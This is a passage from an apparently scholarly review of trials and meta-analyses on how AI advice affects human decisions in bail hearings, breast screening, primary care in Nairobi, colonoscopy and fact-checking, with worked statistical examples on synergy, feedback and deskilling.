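The first-year data were roughly a fifth of the information the trial would eventually produce, and Ben-Michael and colleagues call their analysis an illustration of the method. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results, from 30 months of cases and two years of follow-up. It compares decisions and outcomes but does not update the error-rate analysis.

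Commissioners responded to the advice. Among arrestees with a risk score of 5 out of 6 for new crimes, 45% received signature bonds when the printout was available and 58% when it wasn't. But 28% of all arrestees in the printout group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group. The researchers also found no significant differences in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Their conclusion that the tool "simply had no effect" is a little too strong, because the summary gives no confidence intervals.

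One of two likely explanations that Danser and colleagues offer is that the scores were not very informative. People with high scores for missing court dates missed them only slightly more often than people with low scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review in which six pretrial tools, including the PSA, had AUROCs of only 0.64 to 0.73.

Second, the bail decision itself may have had little effect on arrestees' behaviour. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would offend or miss court under one bail decision but not under another. In the first-year data, the printout aligned about 6 more decisions in every 100 with the recommendation. If 5% of the arrestees whose decisions changed would behave differently as a result, the advice could have changed the behaviour of about 3 people in 1,000. With bail decisions affecting so few people's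 behaviour, even a much better score would have been unlikely to produce a visible effect.

According to Clark-Bernhardt's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019), the county planned to print the PSA for every eligible defendant from January 2020. The final summary came four years later. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that risk tools elsewhere have also had at most modest effects on real pretrial and sentencing decisions.

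### A score that reorganised breast screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of the Swedish MASAI trial. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains. The AI therefore determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, in addition to helping them detect suspicious areas.

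The main outcome was the rate of **interval cancers**, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening result and before the next screening is due (or within two years, for women who have had their last screening). Counting them partly solves the selective labels problem, because some of the cancers that screening missed are diagnosed later.

| | With AI | Ordinary screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
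| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly succeeded. AusDoc and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* both present the 12% as a reduction caused by the AI, but a difference this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

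There is better evidence that screening with AI found more cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 29% increase and 44% less reading for radiologists. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. About 82 more were found later in the AI group and 93 in the other group, which brings the totals to 420 and 355. Random groups of this size should have similar numbers of cancers. Chance may explain part of the gap, but dozens of cancers in the group that had ordinary screening were probably still undetected after two years.

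Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from finding cancers that would not otherwise have come to light within two years. Sensitivity would still have risen to about 78% if the AI had found the same additional cancers but the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93. Some women with these additional cancers may benefit greatly from early treatment, while others may have had tumours that would never have harmed them. The trial's results so far can't show how many women are in each group.

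### Patient outcomes in Nairobi

Researchers have also tested language models in live practice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues evaluated a system using OpenAI's GPT-4o at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have three years of training and see patients on their own. As they typed their notes, the system checked the notes for problems and suggested diagnoses and treatments, with a red alert for the most serious concerns.

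The researchers randomly assigned the 103 officers, rather than individual patients, because an officer who learned something from the AI would carry it over to the next patient. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, though this result was not significant either (the confidence interval ran from 45% lower odds to 8% higher). The direction changed because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 90 patients in the AI group and 585 in the other group, while another had 1,088 in the AI group and 401 in the other. If failures are more common at some clinics, the raw percentages partly reflect where the officers worked.

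Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, and estimate the effect at between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. Although small in absolute terms, 13 fewer would be a large share of the roughly 20 failures per 1,000 that occurred. They also cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

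The officers' recorded decisions did improve. Expert reviewers assessed 2,000 consultations, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI. The odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. Some of this improvement may come from better notes, because the AI prompted officers to write more complete ones and the reviewers relied on them. The use of antibiotics and malaria drugs did not clearly improve, nor did the diagnosis of high blood pressure.

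The benefit may also have been limited because officers relied too little on the AI's advice. Reviewers considered 92% of 1,000 pieces of red-alert advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The reviewers thought the officer's response was justified in only 28%. The measured effect was probably reduced further because officers worked alongside colleagues from the other group and a software error briefly gave some of the control group access to the AI.

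Better decisions may also do little for patients who would recover anyway, a point co-author Alastair Denniston makes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The tool may still matter a great deal to a few patients. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who says it led her to refer an infant with a heart defect she would otherwise have missed. One such referral among thousands of patients with fevers or coughs would barely affect the 14-day failure rate.

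### Which part of the change mattered

In all three live trials, the AI group received more than a prediction. The Dane County printout included a summary of the arrestee's criminal history, and the lawyers on both sides had the printout too. Any change in decisions could have come from the score, the recommendation, the convenient summary or a lawyer's argument based on any of these. In Nairobi, officers may have taken more care because they knew software was checking their notes.

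MASAI's gain is the hardest to attribute to a particular cause. Radiologists might have found more cancers because the software marked suspicious areas, because they knew a mammogram had a high score, or because the sorting changed how they worked. The last explanation is plausible because a pile of high-scoring mammograms contains many more cancers than an unsorted one, and Evans and colleagues' results suggest that radiologists miss fewer cancers when cancers are common. If so, sorting could have produced some of the gain even if radiologists had seen no scores or marks.

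A hospital needs to know which part of the arrangement mattered if it wants to keep two readers for every mammogram or use the marks without the sorting, but not if it plans to copy the whole arrangement. Researchers could test the parts separately by adding two groups to the trial. In one, the score would decide how many radiologists read each mammogram, but the radiologists would see neither scores nor marks. In the other, two radiologists would read every mammogram with the marks visible. But each part probably has a smaller effect than the whole, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many participants. That is rarely practical for a trial that already needed more than 100,000 women, so the separate effects of a prediction and its confidence value are much easier to study in experiments with past cases.

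## What many experiments show together

Most experiments on AI-assisted decisions are too small to settle much alone, so researchers pool their results. The analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers work published between January 2020 and June 2023. Their search found 5,126 papers, and they kept the 74 that reported results for the human alone, the AI alone and the human with AI. Those papers describe 106 experiments, which supplied 370 comparisons, or effects, because many tested several displays or used several measures.

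The search probably missed many medical studies. An abstract had to contain both a word such as "human", "expert" or "participant" and a phrase such as "experiment" or "user study". An abstract about "radiologists" in a "reader study" could easily have met neither requirement. Vaccaro and colleagues also followed citations to and from the papers they had found, which may have caught some of the missing studies.

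### Putting different measures on one scale

The experiments measured performance in different units, such as percentage correct or error in dollars. To combine them, the team converted each result to **Hedges' g**, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (SD) of people's scores, with a small correction for sample size:

g = (average with AI − average for the baseline) ÷ SD × (1 − 3/(4N − 9))

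Here N is the total number of participants in two separate groups. If the group working alone averages 70%, the group using the AI averages 76%, and scores have an SD of 10 percentage points, the uncorrected figure is 0.6. With 40 participants in total, g is 0.59, and with 10 it is 0.54.

| Human with AI compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
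| The better of human alone and AI alone (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, people would score about 6 points higher with the AI than without it, but about 2 points lower than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

A larger g doesn't always mean that the AI helped more, because the same gain in accuracy can produce a different g depending on the length of the test. Some experiments scored people on 500 images and others on only 15, and luck affects scores more on a short test. Suppose people's true accuracy averages 70% with an SD of 5 points. Luck raises the SD of their scores to about 13 points on a 15-image test, but only to 5.4 on a 500-image test. A gain of 6 points would then give a g of about 0.5 in the short test and 1.1 in the long one.

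The augmentation figure is probably too high. Small experiments tended to report larger gains over the human alone, which often happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern for synergy. They did not correct either average, because corrections can overshoot.

### How widely the results vary

Sampling error accounts for 2% of the variation in the synergy results. Nearly all the rest reflects real differences between experiments or between conditions within them. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a variance of 1.19, which is a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about −2.4 and 1.9, and about 42% are above zero. That share is close to the raw result for decision tasks scored by accuracy, where 140 of 315 effects (44%) showed synergy. The same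 calculation for augmentation implies that the AI made people worse in about one comparison in six.

A hospital therefore can't use −0.23 as a forecast for its own radiologists. Experiments with images, which most expert studies use, averaged 0.07, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.36. Experiments with purely numerical data averaged −1.08. The average also rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023, though researchers may have changed their tasks and designs as well as their AI systems.

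### Who was better to begin with

The clearest pattern is that synergy averaged 0.46 when the human did better alone and −0.54 when the AI did. The overall average is negative partly because researchers more often tested AIs that outperformed their participants, and these cases supplied 249 of the 370 effects. If the proportions were reversed, a simple weighted average would be about +0.13.

Vaccaro and colleagues attribute this to better judgement of when to trust the AI, but the same pattern can arise even if people judge advice equally well in both situations. Suppose a person adopts the AI's answer in half the cases where only the AI is right, and in a fifth of the cases where only the person is right:

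| Correct out of 100 | AI better alone | Person better alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 10 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 20 |
| AI alone | 80 | 70 |
| Person alone | 70 | 80 |
| Person with AI | 60 + 10 + 8 = 78 | 60 + 5 + 16 = 81 |

This person does worse than the AI in the first column and achieves synergy in the second. The person also gains more over working alone when the AI is better (8 cases, compared with 1). The pooled results again agree, with augmentation of 0.74 when the AI was better and 0.40 when the human was. The explanation may be that people had the final say in over 95% of the systems and tend to keep their own answers.

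Giving the person and the AI separate parts of the task might avoid this problem, but only three of the 106 experiments tried it. In one, by Lee and colleagues, physical therapists reviewed an AI's analysis of each patient and gave feedback on the features it used. The AI then made an assessment, which was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, people and an AI divided the work of summarising texts, but people working alone did best. The average effect across the three experiments was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

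### Experts and confidence values

Neither participants' expertise nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to synergy or augmentation. Interpreting the result for experts requires knowing how many effects came from them. The supplement lists 235 of the 370, but this is misleading because some of its counts and p-values seem to be in the wrong rows. For example, the interval for synergy among non-experts excludes zero but has a p-value of 0.26 beside it, while the interval for experts includes zero but has a p-value of 0.006.

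Moving the counts and p-values down one category makes them fit the intervals. It also changes the number of effects with explanations from 142 to 172, which matches a later recount by another team. The number of expert effects then becomes 101, or 27%.

Average synergy was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts, but the data are too imprecise to show that expertise doesn't matter. The interval runs from −0.51 to 0.04 for experts and from −0.42 to −0.04 for non-experts. If we treat the two groups as independent, the true difference between them could be about 0.33 in either direction, which is larger than the average loss.

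The confidence results are similar. Synergy averaged −0.12 with confidence values and −0.29 without them, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.45. A benefit near the top of that range would more than cancel the average loss. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to focus less on confidence displays, explanations and participant type, but their data don't justify going that far.

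These comparisons are also between different experiments. Experts usually do harder tasks than laypeople, with different AI systems, and a benefit of expertise could disappear in the average if advice is harder to judge on those tasks. Confidence values might help when they are calibrated and do harm when they aren't, and these effects could cancel out in the average. Comparing groups on the same task is more informative. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which medical students deferred to wrong AI advice more than experienced doctors did, in line with the smaller mammography and aneurysm studies.

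Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies, all from healthcare. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that they found AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but synergy was less common than expected. Clinicians also did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

### Does outcome feedback help?

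Participants might do better if they could learn how good the AI is. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and recorded whether participants received outcome feedback, meaning the correct answer after each case. Only 10 included it. The typical study had one session, no practice and 30 cases.

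Even with feedback, 30 cases are few to learn from. In the first column of the table above, the person and the AI disagree on 30 cases in 100, and the AI is right on 20 of those. A participant who sees 30 cases would meet about nine disagreements. By chance, for about one participant in seven, the AI would be right on no more than four of the nine, and that participant could reasonably conclude that the AI was less accurate than they were. Learning which kinds of case the AI gets wrong would take even more cases.

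Berger and colleagues used a method that averages many statistical models, some of which allow for publication bias. It gives 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| Experimental conditions | Effects | Average synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
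| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The evidence that feedback matters overall is weak. The data are 2.4 times as likely if feedback makes a difference as if it doesn't, so someone who started with even odds would end up about 70% sure that it does. Among conditions with explanations, the ratio is 21, or about 95% sure from the same starting point. Among conditions without explanations, the ratio is 0.59, which is slight evidence of no difference. This pattern makes sense if an explanation gives people something to check and feedback tells them whether the check worked. For example, a doctor might notice that the AI's diagnosis depends on a patient's age, then learn from feedback that such diagnoses are often wrong.

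However, none of the 74 papers randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose tasks that people can learn quickly, and those tasks might produce more synergy even without feedback. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, adding one other study characteristic each time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. But these checks can't rule out differences that nobody recorded, or several differences acting together. The most favourable result also rests on 24 effects from at most ten papers, and its interval includes zero.

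Some evidence comes from three studies with data on every case, in which participants increasingly sided with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals to learn from, but not otherwise. Most papers reported only an average over all cases, which mixes early mistakes with anything people learned later, so the pooled figures could understate the benefit of feedback. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments that vary the opportunity to learn can settle the question. Their preprint, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (2026), said that explanations increase synergy "only" when people can check the AI through feedback, but the published version more cautiously says "mainly".

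### Physicians who saw their patients' outcomes

Two experiments with 223 physicians, reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), give reason to doubt that seeing outcomes is enough. The researchers recruited the physicians through Prolific, an online survey platform, and relied on their own statements that they were doctors. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

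The patients' labels had no bearing on whether they recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference between the two recovery rates.

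| Experiment and AI label | Share treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First, less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second, highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second, less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' choices made the labels look more accurate than they were. In the first experiment, they withheld an effective drug from many patients in the "less sensitive" group, so about 48% of that group recovered, compared with 65% of the other. Anyone who looked only at these overall recovery rates would have seen support for the AI. To find the error, a physician had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other.

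Even that comparison was not decisive, because a typical physician in the first experiment treated only about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, chance alone could make the recovery rates differ by up to about 28 percentage points. The physicians' ratings differed by 18.5 points. A careful statistician who trusted the AI at the start could still have believed at the end that the labels meant something. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them that the system was unproven.

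The mistake about the useless drug is harder to excuse. A typical physician in the second experiment treated about 34 patients and left 26 untreated, enough to rule out an effect anywhere near the average rating of 57. But many physicians may have taken the question to be about how often treated patients recovered, and not subtracted how often untreated ones did. For patients labelled highly sensitive, the average ratings were close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered in both. Failing to subtract would be a serious error in judging a drug, but not over-reliance on AI.

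The team's earlier experiments with anonymous internet users, which did not attribute the labels to an AI, produced the same pattern. The physician experiments had no comparison group without labels or with labels from a human, so they can't show how much the mention of AI mattered. In the first physician experiment, participants who thought the AI was more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more.

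These results are compatible with the pooled findings on feedback. A patient who recovers after treatment might have recovered anyway, whereas a participant who learns the correct species of a bird knows at once whether the AI was right. The physicians also saw no explanation of the labels and no facts about the patients that they could use to check the labels, and Berger and colleagues found no benefit from feedback without explanations. The labels might have misled the physicians even more if they hadn't seen the outcomes, but every physician saw them. Hiding the outcomes from a randomly chosen half would have shown whether the physicians learned anything from seeing them.

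## What carries over to other settings

A hospital that wants to act on a published result will usually differ from the study in its doctors' training, its patients' mix of conditions, and the AI it can buy, which is newer than the one studied. Each of these differences affects results differently, so it is best to consider them one at a time.

### Other experts

Several of the small studies described above found that AI helped novices but did little for specialists, and a larger study in live practice found the same pattern. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 examinations by 13 Norwegian endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera. Each worked without AI, then with software that marks possible polyps on the screen, then without it again. The table shows how often they found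 a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 past examinations | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors already found polyps more often than their seniors did (first column), which doesn't support the natural explanation that the software supplies a skill novices lack. The less experienced doctors had different patients, may have overestimated the size of polyps, and seem to have inspected the bowel for slightly longer. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the senior doctors may also have been less enthusiastic about the software. If so, a hospital whose senior doctors like the tool might see a gain that readers would not expect from this study.

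The group averages also don't show the large differences between individuals. With the AI, one senior doctor's detection rate rose from 14% to 22% and another's fell from 29% to 21%, although chance and differences between patients could explain much of this.

Results can also differ between hospitals that use similar tools. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas, polyps that can become cancer, in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. In a three-month trial at her own institution, the rates were 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without it, and the unit did not continue with the system. The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial can't show whether the benefit was absent there or hidden by chance.

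### Another case mix

A change in how common a disease is changes what an AI's flag means, as the earlier calculation showed. The case mix can also change the average effect of showing people the AI's output. Suppose a test finds that an AI raises doctors' accuracy when it is confident and lowers it when it is uncertain:

| | Effect on accuracy | Share of test cases | Share of the hospital's cases |
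|---|---|---|---|
| AI confident | +4 points | 60% | 90% |
| AI uncertain | −6 points | 40% | 10% |

The average effect in the test is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0. In the hospital it would be 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3 points. The researchers' finding of no average effect would be correct for their cases but not for the hospital's.

This calculation, called reweighting, assumes that the effect within each group stays the same when the mix changes. That assumption can fail if the cases within a group differ, for example if the uncertain cases in the test were diseases that look alike and the hospital's are mostly blurred images. It can also fail if the new mix changes how doctors behave. A doctor who sees a confident prediction nine times out of ten may stop looking carefully, which could make the harm in the uncertain cases larger or smaller than 6 points.

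Reweighting also can't supply results for types of cases that the test left out, such as the aneurysms that the software missed in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The forecast's precision depends on how precisely the test estimated the effects. If the standard errors are 1.5 points for the confident cases and 2 for the uncertain ones, the hospital's forecast is a gain of 3 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 5.7.

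The hospital should first check that the AI itself works on its patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a sepsis-detection model that was already in clinical use but had an AUROC of only 0.63 when researchers tested it on outside data.

### A forecast that researchers tested

Researchers rarely test whether a forecast of this kind comes true. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) did so in a fact-checking experiment with members of the public. Two of the three researchers also worked on the experiment with 227 radiologists. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true and could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their probability estimates. The AI was GPT-4o without web access, and the researchers calibrated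 its probabilities.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's probability. When that probability was 50%, no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by adopting the AI's answer.

The researchers then assumed that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Someone who sees "57%" should be right equally often whether that is the AI's figure for one statement or the average for a whole group of statements. They used this assumption to predict the results of arrangements they had not yet tried, and tested the predictions on about 2,000 new participants.

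| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without AI | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. All the predictions were within 1.6 points of the measured result, which is encouraging for forecasts of this kind, at least when the people, the task and the AI stay the same. The largest error was for people without AI, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements that the AI was confident about were also easier for people. The hospital's forecast could be wrong for the same reason if the AI's confidence partly reflects how easy a case is for everyone.

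### What the fact-checkers and the radiologists had in common

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, like the fact-checkers, gave the AI's predictions too little weight, but the best way to use the AI differed. Showing the radiologists a prediction helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain, so it was better to withhold the prediction in some cases. With the fact-checkers, the best arrangement was to give people the statements the AI was uncertain about and show them its probability. Seeing the probability on those statements added only 0.2 points, though, which could easily be chance, so the contrast with the radiologists is weak.

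Fact-checkers and radiologists also seem to under-respond to AI predictions for different reasons. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, a fact-checker's own evidence favours "false" by 2 to 1, and the AI's prediction favours "true" by 4 to 1. If the two are independent, an ideal decision maker multiplies the odds and gets 2 to 1 for "true", or 67%. With the weights the researchers estimated, a typical fact-checker would arrive at 50%, mainly because she gives her own evidence too much weight. A typical radiologist in the equivalent position would arrive at about 44%, because he gives the AI's evidence far too little weight.

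Warning people about their overconfidence could help fact-checkers but would do little for radiologists who judge their own evidence well and distrust the AI. A hospital that copied this remedy from the fact-checkers might therefore address the wrong problem. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. This is only a hypothesis, since the two groups did different tasks with different AI systems.

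### A stronger AI

Most published experiments used AI systems that are now out of date. A better AI makes its users more accurate if they follow it at all, but it can also turn a useful human check into a harmful one. Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of an AI's errors and changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones:

| AI's accuracy | Errors corrected per 100 cases | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
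|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12 | 7 | 75% |
| 80% | 8 | 8 | 80% |
| 90% | 4 | 9 | 85% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. If the reviewer corrects a share *c* of the errors and spoils a share *s* of the right answers, the review raises accuracy only when the AI's own accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *s*), which is 80% here. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 40% of its errors raises accuracy only by spoiling less than about 2% of its right answers.

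Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated how this would work in fact-checking. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, web search and 5,000 of the statements, then calculated what would happen if people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
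| Best division of the work | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that go to people in the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Giving people the final say raises accuracy by 0.8 points with GPT-4o but lowers it by 3.4 points with the stronger model. People with the stronger model would still be far more accurate than the participants who worked without AI, whose accuracy was 68.9%. So a finding of augmentation may well hold after an upgrade that eliminates synergy, and a hospital whose doctors must make the final decision should still want the better AI.

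The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are projections, because no participants saw its answers. People who learn that a model is nearly always right might overrule it less often than the projection assumes, and its remaining errors might be harder to spot. The model's accuracy is also uncertain, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the reference standard. If those 20 are typical, the true error rate is closer to 5% than to 14%, and people have even fewer errors to correct.

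### From the laboratory to the clinic

Experts may also behave differently when a real patient depends on them. *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur et al., 2008), a study that did not involve AI, compared nine experienced radiologists' readings of mammograms in a laboratory with the original clinical decisions on the same images. The radiologists performed better in the clinic, and their results there varied less from one reader to another.

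Evans and colleagues' radiologists, by contrast, missed fewer cancers in the laboratory, perhaps partly because they raised more false alarms there. If both results are right, experts do not always do better when the stakes are real. The case mix changed along with the stakes in both studies, so neither can show the effect of the stakes alone.

An AI's effect is the difference between the decisions experts make with it and without it. This difference could stay the same even if experts perform better or worse overall, but it may depend on how many errors there are to prevent. Suppose an AI helps radiologists find half of the cancers they would otherwise miss. If they would miss 20 in 100 cancers in the laboratory and 12 in 100 at work, the AI will prevent ten misses per 100 cancers in the laboratory but only six at work. If they would instead miss more at work because cancers are rare there,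 the laboratory study will understate the benefit.

### Months of use

Most experiments end after a session or two, before users can form habits. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The software was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

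In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before they began using AI regularly and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If regular use of AI caused this fall, trials that compare examinations with and without AI may overstate its benefit, because the doctors have become worse at working without it.

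But anything else that changed over those months could also have lowered the rate. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more often male, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou points out that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could make a large difference. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination in both periods, 0.062 and 0.063, but these were too rare for a precise comparison.

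The Norwegian doctors' detection rates did not change significantly after the software was removed, which seems to contradict the Polish result. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for about half of their examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Doctors may search less actively while they are used to prompts and recover the habit later, in which case they have not lost a skill.

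The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval runs from about a 5-point fall in detection to a 2-point rise, so a fall somewhat smaller than the Polish one is possible. The less experienced group had gained well over a year of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, cites a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, as reassuring because detection without AI did not decline over three years, but doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time.

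Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study had a comparison group that never used the AI software. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then test them all without it.

### Open-ended advice

The changes discussed so far all keep the same kind of task, in which the AI picks an answer from a fixed list and researchers can check it. A language model may instead write several paragraphs that suggest diagnoses, give reasons and recommend tests. A doctor might accept one diagnosis, reject one of the tests and act on a warning. The measures of over-reliance and under-reliance don't cover this mixed response, because they require a single answer that the doctor either adopts or rejects.

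Scoring is also harder. Where there is no agreed answer, researchers have to ask other experts to grade the decisions, and graders may prefer a well-written answer to a better one. The fuller notes in the Nairobi trial may have swayed the graders in this way.

Language models can also give reasons for their answers. Reasons help if the reader can check them, as they did with the law school questions in Cohen and colleagues' third experiment. But a model can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. Sánchez cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians even though they had been trained to use AI.

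The results so far are mixed. In the pooled analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, synergy averaged −0.27 when people chose from fixed options and 0.19 when they produced open-ended content. The second figure comes from only 34 effects, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.48. Creating a text or an image also differs from judging advice about a patient.

Results also vary among trials with doctors. In one that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. In *From Tool to Teammate*, AI raised clinicians' scores by 7 to 10 points. The second trial specified when clinicians would see the AI's opinion, which may have helped, but the trials differed in other ways. Because results can vary this much between two trials of the same kind of task, studies of X-ray classifiers are a weak basis for predicting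 how much a chatbot will help doctors.

### People who supervise AI systems

Some people's job is to check the AI itself. Technology companies pay raters to judge models' answers, and employers and banks may rely on staff to catch an AI's bad recommendations. Researchers have begun to study this work directly.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online raters to check 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was correct on 87.7% of them, and the majority vote of several raters was correct on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters were more accurate (71.3%, compared with 60.5%). Using the raters' answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

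Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the raters could also see the search results and quotations that the AI had found. When they saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence as well, they relied on the AI too much. But as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the displays that pushed them towards an answer did harm. A test with new raters would therefore have been a poor guide to how experienced raters would use the tool.

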